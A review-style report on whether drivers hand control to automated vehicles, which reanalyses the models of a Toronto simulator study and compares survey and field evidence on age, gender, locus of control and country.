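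Familiarity with automated vehicles made no difference to the overall handover rate, but with only 33 drives by unfamiliar people, the experiment could have missed an effect of ten percentage points or more. The latent class model gives familiarity a coefficient of 16.6 in one of its two hidden groups, drivers who tend to believe that events depend on their own actions. Taken literally, that means familiarity multiplies the odds of a handover by about 16 million. Coefficients this large usually appear when nearly everyone with some characteristic makes the same choice, because the coefficient can then keep growing without worsening the model's fit. In the same group, the coefficient for a night drive with a task is also 16.6, with the same t-statistic of 13.5. This suggests that the model could not separate the two effects, so the familiarity coefficient is not good evidence that familiarity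 matters.

The result for time in automation is more believable. Among people who handed over once, familiarity raised the share of the trip in automation by 0.40 standard deviations (t = 2.06). With the rough standard deviation of 25 points estimated earlier, that is about ten percentage points, or 30 seconds of a five-minute drive. In the model that groups drives into low, medium and high use, the coefficient for familiarity is 1.17 (t = 1.86). By this reference's calculation, that would lower a typical drive's chance of falling in the low group from 65% to 37%. So familiar drivers may be no more likely to hand over but may leave the car in control for longer. However, both models include acceleration, which may partly result from when people handed over, and including it could distort the other estimates.

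### Does trust cause use, or follow from it?

Trust and self-confidence probably both help decide who drives. The best evidence that trust affects use comes from experiments that changed something that should alter trust. When Lee introduced faults into the plant, operators' trust fell, and the effect lasted over several trials. Their use of the controllers followed the balance between trust and self-confidence. But a fault is a good reason to switch to manual control whatever the operator's attitude, so this evidence is not conclusive. A cleaner test changes what people believe about the automation but not the automation itself. Jeevanandam and Jain cite a 2018 study in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler manipulated drivers' trust by varying how they introduced an automated car. Higher trust went with greater reliance on the car.

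The sessions run by Metz and colleagues are evidence that use builds trust, because trust rose as people used the system. The study had no comparison group that came to the simulator six times without using automation, so some of the increase may come from general comfort with the setting. People may also trust the system for a less rational reason. Patton describes a 1989 argument by Thomas Sheridan that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to be able to trust it. A commuter who reads messages every morning while the car drives has a motive to believe that this is safe.

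Lee and See describe the two directions as a loop. Trust shapes the intention to use the automation, using it produces information about how it performs, and that information changes trust. Drivers who start with slightly different levels of trust could therefore end up trusting the car to very different degrees. A driver who trusts the car just enough to try it in a traffic jam sees that it drives well and tries it again the next day. Another who trusts it slightly less keeps driving and learns nothing about how the car performs, so he may be just as doubtful a year after buying it.

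## Which kinds of driver hand over more?

If a little extra trust at the start can lead to much more use later, it would help to know in advance which drivers will begin with more trust. Ansar and colleagues suggest that insurers could use findings like theirs to design personalised policies, but that would work only if things an insurer can easily find out, such as a driver's age or licence, predict what the driver does.

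Most research on this question uses surveys, which ask people whether they would use or buy an automated car. The Toronto experiment recorded what different kinds of people did:

| Trait | Group | Drives | Handover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 24 | 36 | 75.0% |
| | 25 to 29 | 64 | 82.8% |
| | 30 to 39 | 57 | 68.4% |
| | 40 to 65 | 15 | 73.3% |
| Gender | Women | 55 | 76.4% |
| | Men | 117 | 75.2% |
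| Driving experience | Under 2 years | 31 | 77.4% |
| | 2 to 5 years | 26 | 73.1% |
| | 5 to 10 years | 49 | 79.6% |
| | Over 10 years | 66 | 72.7% |
| Licence | Ontario learner's (G1) | 15 | 86.7% |
| | Ontario intermediate (G2) | 26 | 73.1% |
| | Ontario full (G) | 87 | 69.0% |
| | From outside Ontario | 44 | 86.4% |

Some traits also affected how long people left the car in control. The next table comes from Ansar and colleagues' linear regression of the share of a trip spent in automation. The last column is this report's calculation, using the rough standard deviation of 25 percentage points estimated earlier.

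| Trait | Coefficient (t-statistic) | Rough effect on a five-minute drive |
|---|---|---|
| Aged over 40 | 0.89 (3.44) | 65 seconds more automation |
| Under 2 years' driving experience | 0.33 (1.51) | 25 seconds more |
| Woman | 0.25 (1.67) | 20 seconds more |
| Licence from outside Ontario | −0.59 (−3.60) | 45 seconds less |

Both tables are less precise than they would be if the 172 drives came from 172 different people. The experimenters could test the same person in rain and in sunshine, but each person's age and gender stayed the same, so these comparisons are between 68 people. If every driver always made the same choice, the standard errors for these traits would be about 1.6 times as large as those calculated by treating the drives as independent.

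### Age

Older people are usually less keen on automated cars in surveys. The largest survey of Level 3 cars in this report, *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars* (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, 2022), covered 18,631 regular drivers in 17 countries for the L3Pilot project. Hardly any of them could have used a Level 3 car, because none were on sale. They rated two statements from 1 to 5: that they intended to use such a car, and that they planned to buy one once it was available. The researchers counted people who averaged 4 or more as intending to use one, and those who averaged 2 or less as not intending to.

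The table shows nine of the countries. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one in the age column means that older people were less keen.

| Country | Intend to use | Don't intend to | Correlation with age | Correlation with being male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 13% | 40% | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Germany | 18% | 30% | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| Sweden | 23% | 29% | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| United States | 26% | 25% | −0.27 | 0.14 |
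| Japan | 28% | 19% | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 26% | −0.27 | 0.08 |
| China | 60% | 1% | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Turkey | 76% | 4% | 0.03 | −0.16 |
| India | 84% | 3% | 0.00 | −0.06 |

Older people were significantly less keen in 11 of the 17 countries and significantly keener only in China. Even in Sweden, where the link was strongest, age accounted for only about 11% of the variation in intention.

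In Toronto there was no steady trend with age. The biggest gap, 14 points, was between people aged 25 to 29 and people aged 30 to 39. By this report's calculation, that gap is 1.9 standard errors from zero, even before allowing for repeat drives. With four age groups, the widest gap is also likely to look large by chance. Ansar and colleagues' simplest model includes a negative coefficient for drivers in their thirties (−0.87, t = −1.90), which would cut the odds of a handover by more than half. But it is hard to think of a reason why people in their thirties would be more reluctant than both younger and older drivers.

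Drivers over 40 handed over control about as often as everyone else, but age had the largest positive effect of any trait on how long they then spent in automation. In the model that sorts drives into low, medium and high use, being over 40 multiplies the odds that a drive falls in the high group by about 33. By this report's calculation, that would raise a one-in-three chance to about 94%.

That is the opposite of what the surveys would lead us to expect, and it depends on very few people. The over-40s made 15 drives, which is about six people at the experiment's average of 2.5 drives each. They handed over in 11 of those drives, and the model leaves out any drive with more than one handover. One or two people who liked to switch the automation on early could have produced the whole effect. People over 40 who volunteer to wear a virtual-reality headset at a university are also probably keener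 on new technology than most people their age.

### Gender

Men were slightly keener than women to use Level 3 cars in most of the countries that Nordhoff and colleagues surveyed. The difference was significant in 11 countries, but in China, India and Turkey women were keener. The correlation between gender and intention to use the cars never exceeded 0.16, so gender explained at most about 3% of the variation in intention.

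*Intention to use a fully automated car* (Payre, Cestac and Delhomme, 2014), a survey of 421 French drivers, also found that gender mattered little. Its model explained two-thirds of the variation in intention, mostly through people's attitudes to fully automated cars and how acceptable they found them. Driving-related sensation seeking came next, and gender was last. It isn't surprising that attitudes to a car predict the intention to use it, since the two questions are nearly the same.

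Women in Toronto handed over control 1.2 percentage points more often than men. If the drives are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 12 points less often to 15 points more often. Women also spent about 20 seconds longer in automation, but that difference could be due to chance.

Ansar and colleagues' simplest model has a coefficient of −0.85 (t = −2.08) for men who hold a full Ontario licence, which would multiply their odds of a handover by 0.43. The licence may matter more than gender, because drivers with a full Ontario licence, men and women together, handed over in 69% of their drives, compared with 82% for everyone else. We can't tell whether being a man makes a further difference without the handover rates for men and women within each licence type. The coefficient of −15.5 for men in one of the latent classes is implausible for the same reason as the 16.6 for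 familiarity.

### Driving experience

In the Toronto data, more experienced drivers did not consistently hand over less, though they have more reason to be confident in their own driving. Drivers with five to ten years' experience handed over most often, in 80% of drives, compared with 77% for those with under two years and 73% for those with over ten.

The time models don't show a clear pattern either. New drivers used the automation for slightly longer, but so did the over-40s, most of whom have presumably been driving for decades. If experience made people rely less on the automation, it would be strange for both groups to use it for longer.

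Drivers with under five years' experience were more likely to hand over on sunny days (coefficient 1.27, t = 1.95), with odds about 3.6 times as high. There is no obvious reason why sunny days would matter to new drivers in particular, and Ansar and colleagues selected their variables partly for statistical significance, so this result may well be a fluke.

Nordhoff and colleagues compared people by age and gender but not by years of driving, so their survey can't show whether inexperienced drivers are keener to hand over control. The effects of age and experience would also be hard to separate, because most people who have driven for a long time are older.

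### Locus of control

The psychologist Julian Rotter introduced the idea of locus of control in 1966. People with an internal locus of control ("internals") believe that what happens to them depends mostly on what they do, while people with an external one ("externals") attribute it to luck, other people or circumstances. Most people are somewhere in between.

The usual hypothesis is that drivers with an external locus of control accept automation more readily because they never felt fully in control. Drivers with an internal locus are thought to rely on their own skill and so be reluctant to give up control. The idea is plausible, and some early evidence about driver assistance seemed to support it.

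In *Investigation of Behavioral Adaptation to Lane Departure Warnings* (Rudin-Brown and Noy, 2002), people typed numbers while driving in a simulator and on a test track. Their cars had systems that warned them when they drifted out of their lane, some of which were deliberately inaccurate. Externals were more likely than internals to report that their trust in the system had grown, whether or not the system was accurate. *Driving Locus of Control* (Gabrhel, Ježek and Zámečník, 2021) cites a later test-track study of adaptive cruise control in which externals took longer to react when the system failed.

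Both results suggest that externals depend more on a system once it is working. This dependence matters for takeovers, but it differs from choosing to switch the system on. A lane warning doesn't drive the car, so the drivers who trusted it gave up no control.

In Toronto, drivers with a more external locus of control handed over less often. Participants scored from 0 to 13, with higher scores meaning a more external locus, and each extra point has a coefficient of −0.20 (t = −2.20) in Ansar and colleagues' simplest model. By this report's calculation, a driver with none of the other traits in the model has an 85% chance of handing over with a score of 3 and a 63% chance with a score of 9. The 95% interval for one point runs from a 31% cut in the odds to a 2% cut, so it only just excludes no effect. It would probably include no effect if the calculation allowed fully for the small sample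 of 68 people. The result also varies in the model with latent classes, where the coefficient is positive within one of the two groups.

Gabrhel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a much larger sample. Interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses in the Czech Republic and questioned 1,065 people, 921 of whom had a driving licence. The drivers rated 30 statements about the causes of accidents, such as "Driving with no accidents is mainly a matter of luck" and "The careful driver can prevent any accident". The questionnaire, from 1987, treats internal and external beliefs as two separate qualities. That structure fitted the Czech answers poorly, partly because several statements had nearly the same meaning, so the researchers cut the list to 15. People who agreed with the internal statements strongly tended to reject the external ones, so the researchers treated them as opposite ends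 of a single scale.

On that scale, locus of control had no detectable link with how likely people thought they were to use an automated car (standardised coefficient −0.016, p = 0.69). Gabrhel and colleagues note that Payre and colleagues had found no link in France either, though women were overrepresented in that sample. The Czech researchers tested the hypothesis with the shorter scale, which fitted well, although Ansar and colleagues describe the study as unable to establish it because the original scale didn't fit.

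The Czech study could still have missed a real effect because its model also included people's beliefs about whether automated cars would prevent crashes. If drivers with an internal locus of control avoid automation because they think it is less safe than they are, holding those beliefs constant would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Including so many similar questions probably also explains an odd result. Locus of control was linked in opposite directions to expecting less severe crashes and to expecting more safety for cyclists, although someone who expects one of these benefits would normally expect both.

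The interviewers also described a car that could drive on motorways and in towns and might need a person only in conditions such as very bad weather, which is closer to Level 4 than Level 3. An internal driver might object more to a car that rarely needs her than to one she uses in traffic jams.

If the effect is real, externals may hand over less in Toronto because they think events are out of their hands and so are less inclined to press a button to change them. They would then tend to stay in the mode they started in, which in Toronto was manual control. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test by starting half of the drives in automation. If it is right, externals should also take over less often than other drivers in those drives.

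### Enjoyment of driving

The Monash study by Tomasevic and colleagues is not evidence that driving enjoyment affects willingness to hand over control, although people who love driving have an obvious reason to keep it. The abstract lists enjoyment and trust among the significant factors, but the results section contains no test of either. Its models cover the traffic situation, the speed, who was driving and how safe people felt.

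Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that enjoyment of driving may explain why people in Germany, Italy, France and Sweden, which they call "classical automobile nations", are less keen on Level 3 cars, but they didn't test this in their analysis. Payre and colleagues measured sensation seeking, which is related to enjoyment, but a driver can enjoy a quiet country road without wanting thrills.

Enjoyment of driving may also matter little for the first Level 3 systems, because they work in slow motorway traffic, which few people enjoy. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how much they enjoy driving, then let them choose whether to hand over on both a congested motorway and an empty, winding road. If the explanation is right, enjoyment should affect the choice mainly on the winding road.

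### Countries

Differences between countries are much larger than those between ages or genders. Nordhoff and colleagues found that 84% of respondents in India intended to use a Level 3 car, compared with 13% in Finland. Intention was generally higher in poorer countries. (One sentence in their results has this the wrong way round, but their figures and discussion support it.) The researchers suggest that people in poorer countries may be less satisfied with existing transport, expect more improvement in safety, or worry less about issues such as privacy and liability.

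Neither age nor survey date explains the differences between countries. The Finnish respondents were 50 years old on average and the Indian ones 35, but age had almost no relationship with intention within either country. The researchers surveyed some countries in spring 2019 and others in spring 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but intention was high in China (2019) and low in Spain and Japan (2020).

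People in different countries may have been thinking of different cars. Before answering, all respondents read that a Level 3 car drives itself only under limited conditions. Roughly three-quarters of the Indian respondents still said that it could operate in all conditions, compared with about 5% of the Finns. Many people in India may therefore have wanted a car that does more than a Level 3 car can, or may have tended to agree with any statement in the questionnaire. This can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the British respondents made the same mistake and only 30% of them intended to use the car.

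The intention score also measures people's general intention to use a Level 3 car and their plans to buy one, not whether they hand over control. Plans to buy depend partly on what people can afford. The questionnaire did ask whether people would use a Level 3 car if they had access to one, and whether they planned to use it in heavy rain, fog or darkness. Nordhoff and colleagues left these questions out of the score because they didn't fit well statistically with the other two.

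*Examining drivers' a priori acceptance of Level 4 automated cars* (2019) surveyed 1,563 drivers about a more advanced type of car and found higher intentions to use it in France than in Australia or Sweden. In the Level 3 survey, France was also ahead of Sweden, but only by 28% to 23%.

The closest evidence to a country comparison of people's actual choices comes from licence type in Toronto. Drivers licensed outside Ontario handed over in 86% of their drives, compared with 72% for drivers licensed in Ontario. By this report's calculation, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, before allowing for repeat drives. The latent class model has a positive coefficient for drivers licensed outside Ontario (1.40, t = 2.30), but only in the more external group. When drivers licensed outside Ontario did hand over, they spent less of the trip in automation.

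Ansar and colleagues suggest that immigrants may be more careful, and so more cautious about automation. That could explain the shorter time in automation but not the higher handover rate. Also, a driver licensed outside Ontario may come from another Canadian province rather than another country.

The two results may simply reflect who is included in the time models, which leave out everyone who drove by hand throughout. Hesitant drivers from outside Ontario may tend to try the automation late in the trip, while hesitant Ontario drivers never try it. The late switchers would then lower the average for drivers from outside Ontario, while the Ontario drivers who never switched would be left out of theirs. If Ontario drivers who handed over spent an assumed 55% of the trip in automation, the model implies about 40% for drivers from outside Ontario who did so. Counting each refusal as zero, the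 averages over all drives would be about 40% for Ontario drivers and 35% for the others. On that basis, drivers from outside Ontario may be more willing to try the automation but not use it more overall.

### Do any of these traits predict behaviour?

None of these traits has predicted handovers reliably. Age has the most consistent link with intention, at least in Western countries, but the Toronto data don't show that older drivers hand over less. Locus of control had an effect in Toronto that contradicted the usual hypothesis, and the larger Czech survey found no effect on intention. Licence type had a clearer effect in Toronto than age or gender, but nobody has explained it convincingly or tested it elsewhere.

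This could mean that the traits don't matter or that the experiments are too small to show their effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between handover rates of 70% and 80%, researchers would need about 290 drivers in each group, each making one drive. The Toronto experiment had 68 people, so it could have detected only traits with very large effects. Insurers would need much better evidence before using these traits to set premiums.

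## How much of the choice varies between people?

Drivers' age, gender, licence and locus of control did little to predict who handed over control in Toronto. People may still differ consistently in ways that no questionnaire captures. For example, one 26-year-old student might hand over control every time in a simulated traffic jam, while another with the same licence never does in the same jam.

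If drivers have consistent habits, carmakers could build cars that learn from a few weeks of driving when their owners are likely to want automation. This would work poorly if a driver's choices vary mostly from day to day.

The shares, ranges and significance tests below are this report's own calculations unless the text credits them to a source.

### Traits, habits and chance

People's choices vary even on the same road in the same weather. Some of this variation comes from traits that researchers measured, such as age, and some from lasting differences they didn't measure, such as how much a person dislikes being driven. The rest occurs within the same person from one drive to the next, perhaps because of mood or a gap in the traffic, and researchers model it as chance.

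A logit model can include all of these:

ln(odds of a handover) = a + b × conditions + c × traits + u

Each driver has their own value of u, which stays the same on every drive. In the model, these values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of s. If s is zero, drivers with the same traits have the same chance of handing over control in the same conditions. The larger s is, the more their chances differ.

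The between-person share is the part of the remaining variation that comes from u:

between-person share = s² / (s² + 3.29)

The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance that the chance part always has in a logit model. One way to picture the model is that each driver has an inclination to hand over, equal to the log odds plus the chance part, which changes with every drive. The driver hands over when the inclination is above zero. The share is also the correlation between one person's inclinations on two different drives, which is why statisticians call it the intraclass correlation.

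The table shows what different values of s would mean if the driver in the middle of the bell curve handed over control 75% of the time.

| s | Between-person share | Handover rates of the middle 95% of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | all 75% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 53% to 89% |
| 1 | 23% | 30% to 96% |
| 2 | 55% | 6% to 99% |

For s = 1, the middle driver's log odds of handing over are ln 3, or 1.10. The middle 95% of drivers have log odds within 1.96 of that, between −0.86 and 3.06, so their handover rates range from 30% to 96%. Drivers can therefore differ widely even when the share is only 23%.

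For comparison, drivers in their thirties had a coefficient of −0.87, one of the larger trait effects in Toronto. This effect would account for about 5% of the variation if the rest were due to chance.

Even a large difference between drivers is hard to detect in a few drives, because it changes how often choices match by only about six percentage points. With s = 1, two drives by the same person in the same conditions would end in the same choice about 65% of the time. Two drives by different people would still match about 59% of the time, because most drives end in a handover.

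### Two ways to model hidden differences

In a mixed logit model, the researcher can choose a coefficient to vary from person to person along a bell curve. If the constant varies, as u does above, some people hand over control more often than others in all conditions. If the coefficient for night varies, some people become keener on automation after dark and others warier. A driver could have a typical constant but an unusual response to night, or the reverse.

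Nobody can observe a driver's u, so the software tries many values along the bell curve. For each value, it calculates how likely all of that person's choices would be, and then averages the results. It adjusts s and the other coefficients until the whole sample's choices are as likely as possible. Drivers who hand over in all four drives, or in none, raise the estimate of s. If each person made only one drive, a lasting habit would look the same as a passing whim.

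Coefficients in a mixed logit model tend to be larger in magnitude than those in an ordinary one. In Toronto, for example, the coefficient for drivers in their thirties went from −0.87 to −1.17. The ordinary coefficient is smaller because it describes an average over drivers with different starting points, which is always flatter than the change for a single driver, which the mixed coefficient describes. The larger coefficient therefore doesn't mean that the effect is stronger than it first seemed.

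A latent class model replaces the bell curve with a few groups. The researcher sets the number of groups, and the software estimates each group's size and how its members choose. Suppose 60% of drivers are keen and hand over control 95% of the time, and the other 40% are hesitant and hand it over 45% of the time. The overall rate is 75%. If a driver refuses once, the chance that he is hesitant rises from 40% to 88%, because hesitant drivers make 22 of every 25 refusals.

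Software set to find two groups of drivers will produce two groups whether or not two kinds of driver exist. If people differ along a bell curve, it will split the curve into a high half and a low half. With only a few choices per person, a two-group model and a bell-curve model usually fit about equally well.

### Did hidden differences improve the Toronto models?

Ansar and colleagues fitted an ordinary logit model, then a mixed logit model in which two coefficients could vary, and finally a latent class model with two groups, which also let some coefficients vary within one group. They conclude that the latent class model fits best, but judging by their published figures, it seems to fit worst after adjusting for its extra complexity.

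The calculation starts from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2L. Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and L is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the choices people made. A lower AIC is better. Ansar and colleagues publish k and the AIC for each model, so L can be calculated as k − AIC/2.

| Model | k | AIC | L | Adjusted rho-squared, recalculated | Adjusted rho-squared, published |
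|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 8 | 172.6 | −78.28 | 0.11 | 0.102 |
| Mixed logit | 10 | 175.8 | −77.89 | 0.09 | 0.127 |
| Latent class | 17 | 181.5 | −73.73 | 0.06 | 0.239 |

Letting two coefficients vary between people raised L by only 0.39. The usual test doubles this to 0.78 and compares it with what two useless parameters would produce by chance, giving a p-value of about 0.7. That p-value is slightly too high because a spread can't be negative, but correcting for this only lowers it to about 0.36. The mixed logit model therefore provides no real evidence that drivers differed in the two ways it allows.

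The latent class model has nine more parameters than the ordinary model and raises twice the log-likelihood by 9.1, about what nine irrelevant parameters would add on average. The comparison is approximate because the latent class model drops some of the ordinary model's variables and adds others.

Adjusted rho-squared measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every drive the same 75% chance of a handover, minus a penalty for complexity. The 75% model has a log-likelihood of −96.72 and the latent class model has one of −73.73, so the latent class model's rho-squared is 1 − 73.73 / 96.72 = 0.238 without the penalty. With the penalty, it is 0.06. The published 0.239 almost certainly leaves out the penalty, whereas the published 0.102 for the ordinary model includes it. The published 0.127 for the mixed logit model matches neither the value with the penalty nor the value without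 it.

Ansar and colleagues note that the latent class model has the highest AIC, and describe this as a trade-off between complexity and fit. But AIC already accounts for both, and the ordinary logit model has the best score. The differences in fit are also small in practice. The typical probability that a model gave to a driver's actual choice was 57% for the simple 75% model, 63% for the ordinary logit, 64% for the mixed logit and 65% for the latent class model.

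### How much did the effect of locus of control vary?

In the mixed logit model, each extra point towards an external locus of control lowers the log odds of a handover by 0.25 on average, and this effect has a standard deviation of 0.15 across drivers. Ansar and colleagues call the variation considerable. Their "confidence interval" of −0.4 to −0.1 is one standard deviation on either side of the average, so it covers about two-thirds of drivers. The effect would be between −0.54 and 0.04 for the middle 95% of drivers, and positive for only about 5%.

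The spread is also not statistically significant (t = 1.52), as Ansar and colleagues note when they compare the mixed logit model with the latent class model.

A person's locus score is the same in every drive, so letting its effect vary between people is another way of giving each driver their own u, with a standard deviation of 0.15 times the score. Taken at face value, this spread implies a between-person share of zero for drivers with a score of 0 (the most internal), about 20% for those with a score of 6 (a standard deviation of 0.9), and about 50% for those with a score of 12. The model therefore assumes that the most external drivers differ most from one another, and no result could have contradicted that assumption.

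The 20% estimate is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the spread runs from zero to about 0.34, which at a score of 6 would mean a share between 0% and 56%.

The other coefficient that could vary was the one for men with a full Ontario licence. It averages −0.77 with a standard deviation of 1.62, so about a third of these men would hand over more readily than otherwise similar drivers. This estimate is based on little data, since drivers with a full licence, women included, made only 87 drives. The t-statistic for the spread is 1.91, just short of the usual threshold. Comparing log-likelihoods is a more reliable test of spreads, and by that test, including both spreads barely improved the model's fit.

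Ansar and colleagues do not report a model in which only the constant varies between people, which would have been the most direct test of whether some people simply hand over control more than others.

### Do "internalizers" vary more?

The paper's headline result about individual differences is that "internalizers", people who think events depend on their own actions, vary more in their willingness to give control than "externalizers". It comes from the latent class model, which estimates each driver's chance of belonging to the externalizer group from their locus score:

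ln(odds of being an externalizer) = −27.7 + 9.77 × score

Under this equation, the more likely group changes at a score of about 2.8 (27.7 / 9.77) on a scale of 0 to 13. Someone who scores 2 has a 0.03% chance of being an externalizer, someone who scores 3 has an 83% chance, and someone who scores 4 is almost certain to be one. The groups are therefore hardly hidden, because the model has divided people by a score that the researchers had already measured. A driver who scores 4 counts as an externalizer even though that score is well towards the internal end of the scale.

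Ansar and colleagues infer from the groups' constants that more participants were internalizers, but a constant measures how readily a group hands over control, not its size. The score dividing the groups was so low that internalizers were probably the smaller group, though the paper does not report how many people had each score.

The coefficients for internalizers are so large that nearly all of the model's predicted probabilities for them are close to 0 or 1. The table applies the published coefficients to a daytime drive.

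| Internalizer | Log odds | Predicted chance of a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, unfamiliar with automated vehicles, score 0 | 8.31 | 99.98% |
| Man, familiar, score 0 | 9.41 | 99.99% |
| Man, unfamiliar, score 0 | −7.19 | 0.08% |
| Man, unfamiliar, score 1 | 1.85 | 86% |
| Man, unfamiliar, score 2 | 10.89 | over 99.99% |

One point on a personality questionnaire would move a man unfamiliar with the technology from almost never handing over control to usually doing so. An effect that large isn't psychologically believable, and perhaps only one or two drivers were unfamiliar men who scored zero.

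Ansar and colleagues base their claim on three spreads estimated within the internalizer group: 0.045 for the effect of locus of control, 0.05 for the effect of being a man and 0.013 for having handed over before. The first two have very large t-statistics, but even a tiny spread can be statistically significant. Together, the three spreads would change the 86% in the table by less than one percentage point for a typical driver, and the other predictions hardly at all. They amount to a between-person share of about 0.1%.

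The model has no spreads for externalizers, so the comparison is between 0.1% and zero. Ansar and colleagues suggest that internalizers may vary more because they attribute outcomes to their own abilities and so develop more varied strategies. They also acknowledge that the spreads are small, that little variation remains within either group, and that the groups' different equations limit direct comparison. For these reasons, the claim should not have been a headline result.

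Another problem is that the published values of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) imply different sample sizes. The mixed logit model's value works out only with 68, the number of people, while the other two models' values need 172, the number of drives. The latent class model therefore seems to have treated every drive as if a different person had made it. If so, it ignored that the same people made several of the drives, which is the only information that can reveal lasting hidden differences.

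### Too few drives per person

The Toronto drivers may still have differed from one another, but each made only about 2.5 drives on average, too few to show much about anyone's habits. People made about two handover drives each in the first wave and about four in the second, so most of the possible comparisons between two drives by the same person come from the 21 people in the second wave.

If s were 1, an experiment of this size would, by a rough calculation, find a significant difference between drivers only about half the time. So the between-person share could be around 23% and a result like the Toronto one would still not be surprising.

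The share also affects how far to trust the comparisons of traits. If s is 1, repeat drives make the standard errors for traits such as age only about 11% larger, compared with 60% in the worst case. The small number of people in groups such as the over-40s is then a much bigger problem for those comparisons.

### Drivers who keep intervening

The clearest estimate of lasting differences comes from the study of 23 BMW employees using adaptive cruise control near Munich. Varotto and colleagues modelled whether each driver left the system alone, switched it off or overrode it with the accelerator in each second of driving. Their model includes a term like u for each driver, with a standard deviation of 0.857 across drivers (t = 4.23).

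Differences between people account for an estimated 18% of the variation in one-second choices, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 32%. Because this share is for one-second choices, it isn't directly comparable with a share for whole drives. A driver one standard deviation above the middle intervenes about 2.4 times as often as the middle driver. The difference hardly matters in any one second, because both drivers will almost certainly do nothing, but it adds up over an hour.

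Each driver overrode the system between 0 and 26 times, with an average of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 5.9, or a variance of about 35. If everyone had the same tendency to override and the same driving time, chance alone would produce a variance of about 4.6. Drivers spent between 334 and 1,936 seconds following another car with the system on, but this difference would add only about 4.4. The remaining three-quarters or so of the variance comes from differences between drivers and the traffic they met.

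By contrast, the counts of switching the system off show no sign that some drivers were more inclined than others to do it. Each driver switched it off between zero and seven times, with a variance of about 3.3, and chance and unequal driving time alone would produce about 3.6. But in Varotto and colleagues' model, which allows for traffic, drivers who overrode the system more also switched it off more, and drivers varied by similar amounts in both. There were only 55 cases of switching off, so either conclusion could be right.

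The model also includes gender and driving experience. Women's odds of overriding were about 37% of men's, and more experienced drivers overrode slightly less often, though the effect of experience was not quite significant. Neither trait significantly affected switching off. The 18% estimate covers the differences that remain after accounting for both traits, and Varotto and colleagues suggest that personality or driving style may explain them.

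Each person drove the route only once, so the model can't separate lasting differences between drivers from the circumstances of a particular drive. If someone overrode the cruise control repeatedly because they were late for a meeting, the model would attribute that to a lasting difference between drivers. People also drove at different times of the morning and evening, in different traffic. If the same people had driven the route again a week later, the share of variation attributed to differences between them would probably have been smaller.

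### Different habits or different reactions?

Drivers may differ in how much they generally use automation, or in how they react when conditions change. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), each participant made four simulated drives, each with a different share of automated trucks in the traffic. Stable differences between drivers accounted for 56% to 62% of the variation in the driving measures, much more than the share of automated trucks did.

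Some drivers consistently spent more time close behind other vehicles than others did, but drivers did not detectably differ in how much adding automated trucks changed that time (p = 0.36). Differences between drivers in how much the trucks changed the time taken to drive through the merging section were closer to significance but did not reach it (p = 0.059).

The participants drove by hand, so this is not evidence about handovers. Lasting differences are also much easier to see in driving, which researchers can measure continuously, than in yes-or-no choices. Still, the result suggests that a model of handovers should first let people differ in their overall willingness, and only then in how they respond to a condition. The Toronto mixed logit model let people differ in their responses but not in their overall willingness. Drivers in the truck study also became faster and followed more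 closely over the four drives, so even a person's general level can change within one session.

### How widely use varies on the road

In *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 people in the Boston area borrowed a Volvo for four weeks and used it as their own. It had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also helps steer. The table shows the share of driving time on motorways and similar roads with either system on.

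| Group | Hours of driving | Weeks 1 and 2 | Weeks 3 and 4 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 36 | 20% | 12% | 17% |
| B (10 people) | 29 | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| C (9 people) | 74 | 62% | 48% | 56% |

Group C used automation for about three times as much of its driving as the other groups, but its members were not necessarily a different kind of person. Their cars had newer software. Their training emphasised the benefits of the systems, and a researcher demonstrated them first. The researchers had also recruited them based on their weekly highway mileage.

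The group totals may also depend on a few heavy users. Calculated from the hours alone, group A's odds of using automation were about 0.16 times group C's, but the ratio was 0.76 in the researchers' regression, which accounts for repeated observations of the same person. Individual drivers made from 8 to 45 trips, so a few people who drove a lot with automation may have supplied most of group C's hours, which could explain the difference. This is a guess, because Reagan and colleagues do not publish each person's use.

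Use of automation fell in all three groups between the first and second halves of the month. A driver's habits in the first two weeks may therefore overstate their later use, particularly when automation is new to them.

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), 14 people who were new to partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. They drove an average of 653 miles each with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, with a standard deviation of 517 miles. A spread that large means that a few people drove very far with Autopilot and many drove much less. If the distances followed a typical skewed pattern (a log-normal curve), the middle 95% of drivers would cover about 130 to 2,000 miles. The average may be too low, because the paper also reports 12,161 Autopilot miles in total, or 869 per driver.

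These distances depend on opportunity as well as willingness, because somebody with a long motorway commute can use Autopilot for more miles than somebody who works nearby. Inattention also varied between drivers. When a driver ignored the car's reminders for too long, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times in the month, and one driver accounted for 12 of them.

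Differences between studies can be as large as differences between people. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a field study for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, 120 drivers had steering and speed automation on together for about 32% of their miles (70,384 of 216,585). Commuters in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* used automation more than 70% of the time on interstates, but the researchers had advised them to use it there whenever they thought it safe. The NHTSA figure also covers a variety of roads, so the two aren't directly comparable.

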